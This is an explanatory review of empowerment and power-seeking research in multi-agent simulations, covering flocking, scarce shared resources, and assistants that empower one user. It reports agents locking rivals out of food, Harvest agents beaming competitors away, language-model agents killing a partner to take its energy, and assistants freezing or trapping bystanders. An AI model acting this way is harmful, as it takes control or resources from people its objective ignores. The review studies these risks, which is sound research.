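These agents are discs on an infinite plane. At each step, a disc can move straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. Its sensor is like a simple retina with 40 segments, and each segment registers whether other discs fill more than half of that segment's field of view. The disc looks four steps ahead, counts the different views that could follow each possible move, and chooses the move with the most. In a deterministic world, empowerment also depends only on the number of distinguishable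 outcomes, so the two rules are closely related.

The sensors help to explain the different results. A disc that leaves its flock soon has a view that stays empty however it turns. When it is near other discs, a small movement changes which segments of its view they fill. The discs therefore stay close together, and moving in the same direction lets them keep rearranging themselves without drifting apart. They also avoid collisions, because the calculation counts no views after a predicted collision.

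Each agent in Shah and colleagues' model senses only its own heading, and its neighbours matter only because they pull on it. They restrict what it can do, whereas other agents increase what the first kind of agent can perceive.

Shah and colleagues point to the sensors when they discuss this contrast, but the two models also differ in other ways. Their flock has a built-in force that aligns neighbours, which selfish agents resist. Charlesworth and Turner included no such force, so their agents lost nothing by aligning. One flock also moves in a closed space whose edges join, while the other moves on an unlimited plane. A fair test of the sensors' effect would change only the sensors.

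With 50 agents and a lookahead of fewer than four steps, individuals increasingly broke away from the flock. Agents that started too far apart or with very different headings formed several smaller groups, because they could not see far enough ahead to find the benefits of a single flock. *Environmental Path-Entropy and Collective Motion* (Devereux and Turner, 2023) uses a slightly different rule, in which agents maximise the entropy of the sequences of surroundings they could encounter. According to ESPCI's *Collective motion & environmental path entropy*, the summary of a talk on this approach, it also leads to cohesive and aligned swarms.

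### Keeping away from unpredictable agents

If other agents count as noise, an agent can gain empowerment by avoiding those it cannot predict. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) tests this with two discs that accelerate constantly and bounce off each other. The first disc chooses how to turn, and its sensor reports its own position and velocity. The paper calculates this disc's empowerment over four steps, with five possible turns at each step, by simulating each of the 625 possible sequences ten times.

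The experiment used three kinds of second disc: one that turned at random, one that moved in a straight line and one that stayed fixed. Near the random disc, the first disc lost substantial empowerment in places where a collision was possible but not certain. The loss was much smaller with the other two, because the first disc could predict the outcome of a collision.

Salge and colleagues then let the first disc maximise its empowerment from a range of starting positions. It avoided the random disc in all but three runs because that disc's movement was uncertain, but it often ran into the disc that moved in a straight line. Where the two discs already overlapped, its empowerment could be higher than on open ground, because the rebound gave it extra speed that it could partly steer. The result would change if collisions did lasting damage, for example by breaking a motor.

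An agent's control depends on how well its own model predicts the other agent, even if the other agent follows a strict rule. Salge and colleagues give the example of a crowded shopping street, where someone who can predict how other people will move can safely pass closer to them. They suggest that an agent with a long enough lookahead might seek out an unfamiliar agent to learn its habits, since this would give it more control in later encounters. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead would keep its distance and never learn those habits.

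Only one disc in this experiment maximised its empowerment. If both had, each would have had to predict an agent that was also trying to predict it.

### Acting as if the others did nothing

Shah and colleagues avoid this circle by having each agent choose its next action as if the others would do nothing. This assumption covers only deliberate control, so the agent still expects the other pendulum to swing and pull on the tendon, or its neighbours in the flock to align. But it cannot anticipate a rival's next push, offer to take turns or threaten to respond, so two pendulums that stand up together have not agreed to do so. These simulations show how short-sighted, selfish agents behave, and agents that could bargain or plan around each other might behave differently.

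The linear approximation describes small pushes well, but a strong agent can make large ones and may then overestimate or underestimate its influence. Neither test system has a resource that agents can use up, so taking control now does not reduce what will be available later.

Charlesworth and Turner show one way to check an assumption about other agents. Their agents expected all the others to keep moving in a straight line, which is nearly true in an aligned flock but would be a poor guess in a disordered one. So they also tried a model in which each agent expected the others to maintain a particular degree of alignment. They ran the simulation, measured the alignment that emerged, and used that value as the expectation in the next run. After a few rounds, the expected and actual values matched, whether the first guess had been too high or too low. But a flock that began with an expected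 alignment (order parameter) below about 0.9 could break into separate groups.

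## Do empowerment maximisers fight over scarce resources?

An empowerment maximiser values a resource only for the options it adds within the agent's lookahead, so scarcity can make such agents compete without making them hoard. The most direct test is a 2014 simulation of three agents that shared a limited food supply. They consumed greedily when food was plentiful and saved it when it ran short, and under severe scarcity they could become indifferent to their own deaths. The agents could not attack each other or block each other's access to the food, so the simulation shows how they competed for it but not whether they would fight over it.

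### What a resource is worth in bits

Suppose an agent holds r units of a resource, such as coins, and can spend any number of them from none to all. If its sensor reports how many it has left, there are r + 1 possible readings, so its empowerment is

E = log₂(r + 1)

The numbers below follow from this formula. They are an illustration, not results from an experiment.

| Units held | Empowerment (bits) | Gain from the last unit (bits) |
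|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 0.17 |

Each unit adds less to an agent's empowerment than the one before, so the total empowerment of two agents depends on how they divide the supply. The total is 3.17 bits if one agent has all eight units and 4.64 bits if each has four.

The even split gives the highest total, but a selfish agent still gains by taking more. An agent with seven units gains 0.17 bits by taking the last unit from its neighbour, which loses a full bit. The agents are rivals, but the contest is not zero-sum because the loss is about six times the gain.

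Diminishing returns do not produce restraint in simulated foragers either. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024) rewards agents with the logarithm of their energy, and they still try to gather as much as they can. The shared pasture starts with 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% per step, which is 2.5 units per agent at first. Each agent needs two units per step to survive and can take up to five, so the growth is enough to keep every agent alive, but the pasture shrinks if they all take the maximum.

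An even split is not always best for the group. Suppose two agents have eight coins between them, and the coins are useful only for buying a boat that costs eight. An agent with all eight coins has one bit of empowerment, because it can buy the boat or not. If each agent has four coins, neither can buy the boat, and both have zero empowerment.

The lookahead also limits how many units are useful to an agent. If it can spend only one unit per step and looks n steps ahead, it can spend at most n units in that time, so its empowerment with r units is log₂(min(r, n) + 1). With a lookahead of three steps, it has two bits of empowerment whether it holds three units or three hundred. If two such agents share eight units, both can reach their maximum empowerment, and neither has a reason to take the remaining two. If there are only four units, the agents compete because they cannot both have three.

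A drawback of this limit is that the agent has no reason to store food for a winter that begins in ten steps. The limit rises if the agent expects to lose some of its stock. If it expects a neighbour to take two units before it can spend them, it needs n + 2 units to keep all its options. Its beliefs about its neighbours may therefore lead it to store extra units that it has no use for itself.

### Seeking control without hoarding

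In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. But a second corkscrew adds little to what its owner can do, so the argument supports acquiring useful things more than stockpiling them.

An agent may destroy material to gain empowerment. In 2014, Salge and colleagues placed an agent in a block world three cells wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. The agent could pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. It estimated its empowerment by sampling 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the different locations where they ended.

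The researchers gave the agent three different bodies, and what it did with the blocks depended on its body. A flying agent dug down and destroyed the blocks it removed, because they were only obstacles to it. A climbing agent used blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. An agent that could neither fly nor climb usually left the ground alone, because it could not have got out of a hole.

This is weak evidence about hoarding, because the agent could carry only one block at a time and its empowerment calculation included only location. But the results suggest another source of conflict. The researchers calculated that the climber and the flyer would each have less empowerment in the world the other had rebuilt than in its own. If the two had shared a world, they might have conflicted over where to put the blocks, even with enough blocks for both.

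### Three agents and one pool

Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, studied three identical agents that share a resource they can use up. The pool holds at most 12 units and regrows by a fixed amount after every turn. In each round, the agents take one turn each in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent can consume two units or idle.

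Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead. An agent that consumes becomes or stays satisfied. An agent that idles, or finds fewer than two units in the pool, drops from satisfied to in need, or from in need to dead. All three agents start in need, so each has to consume in the first round and at least every second round after that. Each agent senses its own condition and the amount in the pool.

The pool is a common-pool resource. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a scheme by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, defines this as a resource that nobody can keep others from using, and where whatever one user takes leaves less for the others.

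Guckelsberger and Polani defined scarcity by comparing the supply with what the agents would consume if they ate on every turn:

scarcity = 1 − (starting pool + total regrowth) / (total greedy consumption)

Over eight rounds, three greedy agents would consume 48 units. Agents that eat only every second round, which the study calls parsimonious, would need 24.

| Scarcity | Starting pool | Regrowth per turn | Supply over eight rounds |
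|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1 | 36 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

To calculate its empowerment, an agent has to predict what the other two will do. In some runs, the researchers had each agent start by expecting greedy neighbours, who eat on every turn. In the others, it started by expecting frugal neighbours, modelled as eating with probability 1/2. When a prediction was wrong, the agent shifted the relevant probability by only 0.1, a rate the researchers chose so that the initial belief would continue to have an effect.

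### Greedy in plenty, cautious when supplies run short

When scarcity was zero and their neighbours were greedy, agents that looked more than one step ahead preferred to consume because, surprisingly, an agent's empowerment fell as the pool filled up.

Under the model's rules, a satisfied agent has more empowerment over two steps when the pool holds two units than when it is full. Starting from two units, if the agent eats, regrowth and the neighbours' consumption bring the pool back to two by its next turn. If it idles, the pool rises to four. The four possible sequences of two actions lead to four different sensor readings, which gives 2.00 bits. A full pool returns to 12 units whether or not the agent eats, so only the agent's own condition can differ. That leaves three possible readings, which gives 1.58 bits.

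The agent therefore eats partly to keep the pool low enough for its own actions to make a visible difference. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking. If the agent's neighbours take slightly more than it expects, the pool may be empty when it needs to eat.

Raising scarcity to 0.25 reversed the preference, so an agent that expected greedy neighbours now preferred fuller pools. At this scarcity, if all three agents eat greedily, consumption exceeds regrowth by three units per round, and a full pool runs out in about four rounds. High levels become valuable because the agent cannot get back to them once the others have drained the pool.

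An agent that expected frugal neighbours ate when the food pool was high and began to save when it fell below a threshold. With a longer lookahead, it saved even at high levels because it could foresee the shortage sooner. These agents saved because an empty pool would leave them with fewer options, not because they had a rule about conserving food.

### Helplessness and indifference to death

At a scarcity of 0.75, the pool starts with 12 units and never regrows. Suppose six units remain, and an agent in need has a lookahead of one and expects its neighbours to be greedy. If it eats, the neighbours take the remaining four units. The agent is then satisfied, but the pool is empty, so it will be in need after its next turn whatever it does, and its empowerment is zero. If it idles, it dies, and its empowerment is also zero. The rule therefore gives it no reason to eat, although eating would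 postpone its death by two rounds.

Guckelsberger and Polani found this indifference when the pool held fewer than seven units, and they call the resulting behaviour suicidal. They compare the agents' situation to what the psychologist Martin Seligman called helplessness, in which an outcome occurs whatever a person or animal does.

An empowerment maximiser avoids dying only if it expects to have some empowerment when it survives. When every future it can foresee has zero empowerment, death is no worse than the alternatives. This qualifies the 2013 claim by Salge and colleagues that empowerment maximisers have a natural drive to avoid dying.

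Looking further ahead can make this worse. With greedy neighbours and a lookahead of six, an agent at this level of scarcity expects to be dead within six rounds whatever it does. Its empowerment is therefore zero in every state, even beside a full pool, and it has no reason to take its first meal. With a lookahead of one, the same agent would eat from the full pool because it does not foresee the famine.

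A different belief about the neighbours can restore the agent's reason to eat. If the same agent, in need and beside six units, expects each neighbour to eat with probability 1/2, independently of the other, then after it eats there is a 3/4 chance that at least two units will be left at its next turn. Its expected empowerment is therefore 0.75 bits if it eats and still zero if it idles.

The table gives the highest empowerment that an agent could have in any state, in bits.

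| Lookahead | Scarcity | Expecting frugal neighbours | Expecting greedy neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.14 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0 |

When food is plentiful, expecting frugal neighbours lowers an agent's empowerment because the model makes them unpredictable. Under severe scarcity, the same belief raises empowerment because the agent expects some food to be left.

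### Which beliefs kept the agents alive

The researchers then measured survival in 21,600 simulations. They combined 27 levels of scarcity, eight lookaheads and the two initial beliefs, and ran each combination 50 times because agents choose at random when indifferent.

After eight rounds, the initial belief made little difference. Survival dropped sharply at a reported scarcity of 0.47, where the pool starts with two units and gains one per turn. The total supply over the run is 26 units, slightly more than three frugal agents need, but it arrives too late. The agents need six units in the first round, and at most five are available by the third agent's turn.

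The agents' initial belief about their neighbours mattered more after four rounds. At scarcities above 0.47, agents that initially expected frugal neighbours survived at a much higher rate. With a lookahead of only one, all three were still alive at a scarcity of 0.75.

At a scarcity of 0.75, frugality gains each agent one round of life. Three agents that eat every second round finish the 12 units in the third round and die in the fifth, while three greedy agents finish them in the second and die in the fourth. The count is taken after four rounds, when the greedy agents are dead and the frugal ones are still alive. The finding is real, but it concerns how long agents can delay starvation when there isn't enough food for all of them.

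Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the lookahead to the time an agent could possibly survive. They also conclude that agents behave most efficiently when they assume that their neighbours will do what is best for the group. In these simulations, agents that expected frugal neighbours became frugal themselves, which helped to make the expectation true. But all three agents started each run with the same belief, so the simulations do not show whether agents would stay frugal if a greedy one arrived.

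Under the model's rules, it might not. At a scarcity of 0.75, if the first agent eats whenever it can and the other two eat every second round, the first agent still dies in the fifth round but spends three rounds satisfied instead of two. The third agent finds the pool empty in the third round and can do nothing in response to the first agent's greed. It dies two rounds earlier than it would have if all had been frugal.

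### What the agents could not do

The agents could affect each other only by changing how much food was left. They could not see or attack each other, or guard the food. The simulation therefore tests whether empowerment maximisers drain a shared supply, which is only one way to compete for it.

The missing actions could matter a great deal. With the pool of 12 units that never regrows, six units remain after the first round and all three agents are satisfied. If one agent could then lock the other two out, those six units would keep it alive for all eight rounds, whereas with frugal sharing all three would die in the fifth.

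Suppose this takes the agent one turn, and it has a lookahead of three and expects its neighbours to be greedy. The table shows how it would evaluate its options, counting death as a single outcome. This extension of the model is illustrative, and nobody has simulated it.

| Action | Situation on its next turn | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Consume | Satisfied, empty pool | 0 |
| Idle | In need, two units left | 0 |
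| Lock the others out | In need, six units left, no competitors | 2.00 |

The agent locks the others out, although its objective doesn't reward harming them. If it expected the others to use little, locking them out would have a smaller advantage over the alternatives but would still have the highest value.

When the resource is plentiful, however, an agent would have no reason to exclude others. With regrowth of two units per turn and two units in the pool, a satisfied agent has 2.32 bits of three-step empowerment if it shares the pool with two greedy neighbours and 1.58 bits if it has the pool to itself. Without neighbours, the pool soon fills up and the agent's meals have no lasting effect on its level. This result depends on the agent having a sensor that reports the level of the pool.

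These figures leave out resistance. If the others could fight back, an attack might put the attacker's own empowerment at risk, and whether it attacked would depend on how strong they were and how well it could predict them.

Other empowerment experiments only partly test whether empowerment maximisers fight over scarce resources. The dungeon adversary pushed the player off a recharge tile, but it had an extra reason to do so because its objective put a negative weight on the player's empowerment. Shah and colleagues found that a strong selfish agent can restrict a weak one, but their agents had no resource to use up.

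### Later simulations

Guckelsberger and Polani proposed, as their next step, to let the agents perceive and affect each other. No such simulation with empowerment maximisers and a depletable resource seems to have been published.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related experiment in which every action would use energy, and an agent that ran low would lose some of its actions or find them less reliable. Since this would reduce its empowerment, the agent should return regularly to places where it can recharge. The paper predicts that if there were several agents, some would have to defend a good position or find a new one, while others might divide the territory without any explicit agreement. It reports no results from this experiment.

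The closest recent experiment with self-motivated agents and food is in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), where agents try to keep their own energy near a set level. In the simplest version, one agent has all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it is fed.

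The agent with the food rarely passed any. Eating guaranteed that its own energy would be high at the next step, while passing carried that 10% risk. The agent let its partner starve for this small advantage, even when it could observe the partner's energy level. It shared only when the researchers made the partner's need part of its own.

These agents did not maximise empowerment. An agent that regulates its energy can have enough, whereas an empowerment maximiser may always seek another option. But the result still supports the point about the eighth unit, that a selfish agent may keep a resource that is worth very little to it even when another agent would value it highly.

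In a game called Harvest, agents trained to collect rewards have the chance to keep others away. Each apple is worth one point, and apples grow back faster where more of them remain. If the agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there again. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) explains that agents are tempted to overharvest because whoever picks an apple keeps the whole benefit, while slower regrowth harms everyone. In its version of the game, the total harvest was highest when only one agent was present.

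*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites Dutta and Sundaram's result in economic theory that users who ignore their effect on others can waste part of a resource's value without exhausting the resource.

In Harvest, however, the agents avoided exhausting the apples by firing a beam that removed competitors from the game for a while. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), agents in earlier work first explored, then stripped the apples, and finally learned to use the beam so that fewer of them were harvesting at once. This let the apples recover without any voluntary restraint.

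*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes a version in which only one of 12 agents had the beam. That agent learned to guard a territory, and it collected more apples than the others although it moved over a smaller part of the map. An agent that can exclude the others has a reason to leave some apples to regrow, because it will be the one to pick them.

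Agents built on large language models vary more. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two of them next to each other in a world without food. Each started with 20 units of energy and lost at least one per step. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take its energy. Neither agent was told to survive.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials, and the models are now old. Still, the eight models behaved very differently in the same famine, so scarcity alone did not determine whether they fought.

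Differences in power also affect whether such agents preserve a resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four language-model agents drew money from a pool of $120. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original amount, so together they could take $60 per round indefinitely. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full, but the pool collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal.

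Sharing may help some agents at the expense of others. In *The Energy Society* (2026), donations in a cooperative setting helped the two agents that ran out of energy soonest stay active longer, but two of the other three began to run out in some runs. The average total for all five agents rose only from about 109 active rounds to 112, out of a possible 150.

Of these results, the territory in Harvest is the closest to what the lockout calculation predicts for an empowerment maximiser. But a Harvest agent earns a full point for each apple, no matter how many it has already eaten, so it always gains from a larger territory if it can defend it. An empowerment maximiser might stop expanding once its territory supplied everything it could use within its lookahead.

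## Who loses control when an assistant empowers one person?

An assistant that raises one person's empowerment can take control away from others who share the space, because its objective does not account for them. Yang and colleagues call such a person a bystander. They trained simulated assistants on small grids and found that the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

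### Helping without guessing the goal

Many assistive systems try to infer what a person wants and then help them get it, which can make things worse if the inference is wrong. An assistant that empowers the person doesn't need to infer their goal. It acts to give them more control over what happens next, and they decide how to use that control. The dungeon companion's objective also included its own empowerment and its influence on the player, but this assistant's only objective is the user's empowerment.

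*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want door B and opens only that one. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It has no reason to open door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

In one simulation, four blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant tried to infer the person's goal and every cell was a candidate, the person reached the goal in only half of the trials. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. When the assistant instead raised the person's empowerment, the person reached the goal in every trial. This took 4.8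 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for a goal-inferring assistant that had only two candidate goals, one of them correct.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended the approach to a cooking game with many more possible states. It also proved that higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward, if the lookahead is long enough and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied the idea to a coding assistant, which writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

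A goal-free assistant may fail to help even its own user, because real goals are not spread evenly. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that such an assistant can prefer influence that is useless to the person. Suppose someone has one of four possible goals. One control panel lets them achieve any of the four, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. Another lets them choose among 16 patterns of coloured lights, which gives 4 bits but achieves none of the goals. The assistant offers the second panel because it gives more empowerment.

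### The person outside the objective

All of these assistants serve one person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that somebody has to decide whom to empower, and warns that a designer could handicap political opponents by reversing the sign of the objective. The same reversal turns a game companion into an adversary. But a bystander can lose control even without a reversed sign, because an assistant can harm people its objective ignores.

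Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms, which gives the manager more flexibility and the rest of the team less. This can happen even if the assistant has no model of the other people, since their lost options are part of its environment.

Assistants built on language models increasingly involve people who never chose to use them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed around a single user. Some of these assistants drew sensitive conclusions about non-users or treated another person's speech as an instruction from the user, so the single-user assumption already fails outside simulations. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is.

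### Defining the bystander's loss

Let J_B be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. The learned policy of the assistant is π_A, and π_ref is a reference policy for the same assistant in the same environment. Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. For example, if the bystander's total is 30 bits with the reference assistant and 24 bits with the learned one, D_B is 6 bits. The walls limit the bystander in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of what the assistant has learned.

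Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. They call an assistant's action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference policy, it raises the user's total for the rest of the episode by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both numbers are positive. Let η measure how much more often the learned assistant chooses such actions than the reference assistant would in the same states. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. The theorem is

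if η · δ_B > ε, then D_B > 0

In other words, the bystander loses overall if the harm from trade-offs is greater than any benefit from the assistant's other actions.

Suppose the assistant's only important decision is whether to push a box into a hallway or step aside. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Assistant's action | User's total (bits) | Bystander's total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the hallway | 24 | 10 |
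| Step aside | 20 | 20 |

The reference assistant pushes the box with probability 0.2, which gives the user 20.8 bits on average and the bystander 18. Pushing is a trade-off because, compared with these averages, it gives the user 3.2 more bits and the bystander 8 fewer. If the learned assistant pushes with probability 0.9, η is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and η · δ_B is 5.6 bits. Stepping aside leaves the bystander 2 bits above the reference average, so ε is 2. Since 5.6 is more than 2, the theorem implies a loss for the bystander. The bystander's average under the learned policy is 11 bits, so the actual loss is 7.

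The condition is less reliable when the assistant makes many trade-offs in a row. Each total already covers the rest of the episode, so adding the losses at successive steps can count the same lost control more than once. The theorem is most useful as a description of how the harm arises. Experiments are needed to find out how often real assistants meet its condition.

### The test grids

To find out, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated environments with a user, a bystander and an assistant. They generated 400 five-by-five grid layouts with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal by the shortest available path. Each gets one point for reaching it, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Neither person's points depend on the other's, so they have no built-in reason to compete.

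The assistant learns by trial and error over episodes of 50 steps. The researchers compared two objectives. The first rewards the assistant for the user's empowerment, and the assistant sees neither person's goal. The second, called goal inference, rewards it for making the user more likely to reach the goal. Despite the name, the second assistant can see the user's goal, so wrong guesses about that goal can't explain any harm it does.

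The assistant also had four levels of ability. At the first, it had a body and could walk around the grid and push boxes. At the second, it could also pull them. At the third, it had no body and could move any box on the grid. At the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for a few steps. The reference policy chose the assistant's actions at random.

The table shows the share of layouts in which the learned assistant disempowered the bystander. The first row gives the results for both assistants with a body.

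| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes, with or without pulling | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives did similar harm when the assistant had a body, and the gaps of five or six percentage points are small for a sample of this size. The harm differed greatly when the assistant could act from anywhere. Both columns used the same grids, so the layout alone does not determine whether a bystander loses control.

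These figures do not show how common the problem would be in an ordinary shared space, because the program that generates the layouts always starts the user in a cramped position with boxes around it and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. This means the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. The percentages also count how often the bystander lost control, not how much it lost.

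### How the bystander loses control

The assistant harmed bystanders in four ways. It could put a box on or in front of the bystander's goal. It could create a bottleneck by moving a box into a narrow passage. It could leave the bystander trapped behind boxes, since its objective gave it no reason to let the bystander out. It could also freeze the bystander, who then had no control until the freeze ended.

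In one hand-designed layout, the user was stuck in a corner and the bystander needed to leave a hallway. The assistant pushed a box to the right, which helped the user but blocked the hallway. It could have pulled the box back afterwards but never did. Yang and colleagues say that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by only moving out of the way. If so, helping the user did not require taking control from the bystander. The bystander lost control because the assistant's objective did not favor a harmless way of helping over a harmful one.

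The conflict did not come from the people's goals either. The researchers made 110 versions of a similar layout, keeping the walls, boxes and starting positions the same but moving the goals and adding a key that each person had to collect before entering a goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. This is a strong result for that one map, but not a second estimate of how often the harm occurs across different maps.

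### Why the goal-inferring assistant freezes people

In a 25-cell grid, a moving bystander is often in the user's way. An assistant with the goal-inference objective gains whenever the user reaches a goal sooner, so it benefits from freezing the bystander when the path is clear. Its objective doesn't penalize this, and because it can see where the user is going, it can tell when a freeze will be useful.

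The empowerment objective gives the assistant a weaker reason to freeze anyone, because it models the bystander as moving at random and so does not account for this bystander being about to walk into the user's path. Some incentive remains, because a frozen bystander cannot step in front of the user during the next few moves, which makes the results of the user's actions easier to predict. In another hand-designed layout, the assistant learned to use the freeze more and more during training, although its only reward was the user's empowerment.

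More ability did not always mean more harm: under the empowerment objective, the assistant that could move any box disempowered the bystander in fewer layouts than either assistant with a body. Without a body, it cannot block a doorway. It can also move a box away from the user directly, whereas a walking assistant can only push a box in the direction it is facing, even if that puts the box where the bystander needs to go.

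Restricting an assistant's abilities therefore does not reliably protect the bystander. In the hand-designed layouts, an assistant that could push but not pull helped the user less than one that could do both, and harmed the bystander about as much. The push-only assistant also could not undo some of its moves. An extra ability is dangerous if the objective rewards using it at the bystander's expense, and freezing is the clearest example.

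### Compared with what?

The freeze results also depend on the reference policy. If one of a random assistant's ten actions freezes the bystander for four steps, it keeps the bystander frozen about a third of the time. A learned assistant that rarely uses the freeze can then look harmless, or even helpful, by comparison. This may partly explain why the figure for the empowerment objective was lowest, at 27%, when freezing was possible.

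An assistant that does nothing is another natural reference, and it could give the opposite answer. Suppose the bystander's total is 33 bits when the assistant stays idle, 30 when it acts at random and 31 when it follows its learned policy. The bystander loses 2 bits relative to the idle assistant, but D_B is −1 if the reference is random. People who complain about a neighbour's robot are usually comparing it with an idle one. The random reference answers the narrower question of whether learning to help the user made the assistant worse for the bystander than acting at random.

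### What a three-step measure can detect

The measurements differ from the formal definition, which matters for the bystander. Someone who always follows the shortest path has almost no effective empowerment, however open the grid is. To avoid this, the program tries each possible first action equally often, then lets everyone move at random until the third step. It measures how much the person's position at that point reveals about their first action.

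The random steps add noise to the result. On open floor without edges, an agent that can stay still or step in four directions scores 0.71 bits by this method. Its empowerment over three steps would be 4.64 bits, because it can reach 25 cells. The score is most sensitive to obstacles right next to the person, and a box four cells away has almost no effect. Adding up the scores over an episode partly corrects for this, since a distant box affects the score when the person comes near it. But if the box has closed off a region that the bystander never approaches, the total may not reflect the loss at all.

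When the program looks ahead, it replaces the assistant's learned behaviour with random moves, so it also misses threats. An assistant that would block the bystander whenever it tried to leave a room gets the same score as one that happens to be standing in the same place. The measure mainly captures harm the assistant has already done, such as a misplaced box or a freeze in progress. For both reasons, it probably underestimates some kinds of lost control.

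The people in these simulations plan a new route when a box is in the way, but they never learn from what the assistant does. A real bystander might stay away from the assistant, complain to its owner or push the box back. Any of these could reduce the harm, although a person who learns to avoid a room has lost some control over it. Yang and colleagues kept the human policies fixed so that any change would come from the assistant. That is reasonable for a first test, but it doesn't show how the harm develops when the same people meet the same assistant every day.

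### Counting the bystander as well

An obvious repair is to reward the assistant for the summed empowerment of both people:

maximise J_U + J_B

where J_U is the user's total. In the earlier example with the box and the hallway, pushing gives a sum of 34 bits and stepping aside gives 40. An assistant with this objective steps aside, and the user has 20 bits instead of 24.

Yang and colleagues tried summed empowerment on the 110 versions of the hallway layout. In the 106 where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the other 48%. An appendix to an earlier version of the study reverses these counts, with 51 layouts showing a gain and 55 showing no significant effect, so "about half" is the safest reading. Where bystanders gained, their empowerment was only 2.08% higher than with a random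 assistant, so most of the benefit came from no longer harming them.

Across the 106 layouts, the user collected significantly less reward with this assistant than with one devoted to the user alone, and the bystander collected significantly more. In the example layout with separately reported results, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

The reduction in the user's control is surprising if the assistant could have helped the user just as well by moving aside. One possible explanation is that a summed objective not only rules out needless harm but also favors reducing the user's control whenever the bystander would gain more than the user loses, even if the bystander was not in difficulty. Another is that training failed to find the policy that was best for both. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not include an objective that helps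 the user as much as possible and uses the bystander's control only to break ties.

Summed empowerment also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as more people share the space. Another way to combine people's interests is the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which is designed to favour those with the least power. Yang and colleagues think that whether the user's loss makes the summed objective a failure depends on whose interests a personal assistant ought to serve. Someone who has paid for an assistant may answer that question differently from the person stuck in the hallway.

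## Does the same rivalry appear under other measures of power?

Rivalry also appears under POWER, a measure of how well an agent could achieve many possible goals from its current position. One agent can lower another's POWER by blocking it, just as it can lower the other's empowerment. Even when neither agent can block the other, they can be rivals for POWER if each has goals that depend on where the other is. The evidence so far is a theorem about simple games and a few grid experiments, and researchers disagree about how far such results apply to trained agents.

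### Control as the ability to achieve goals

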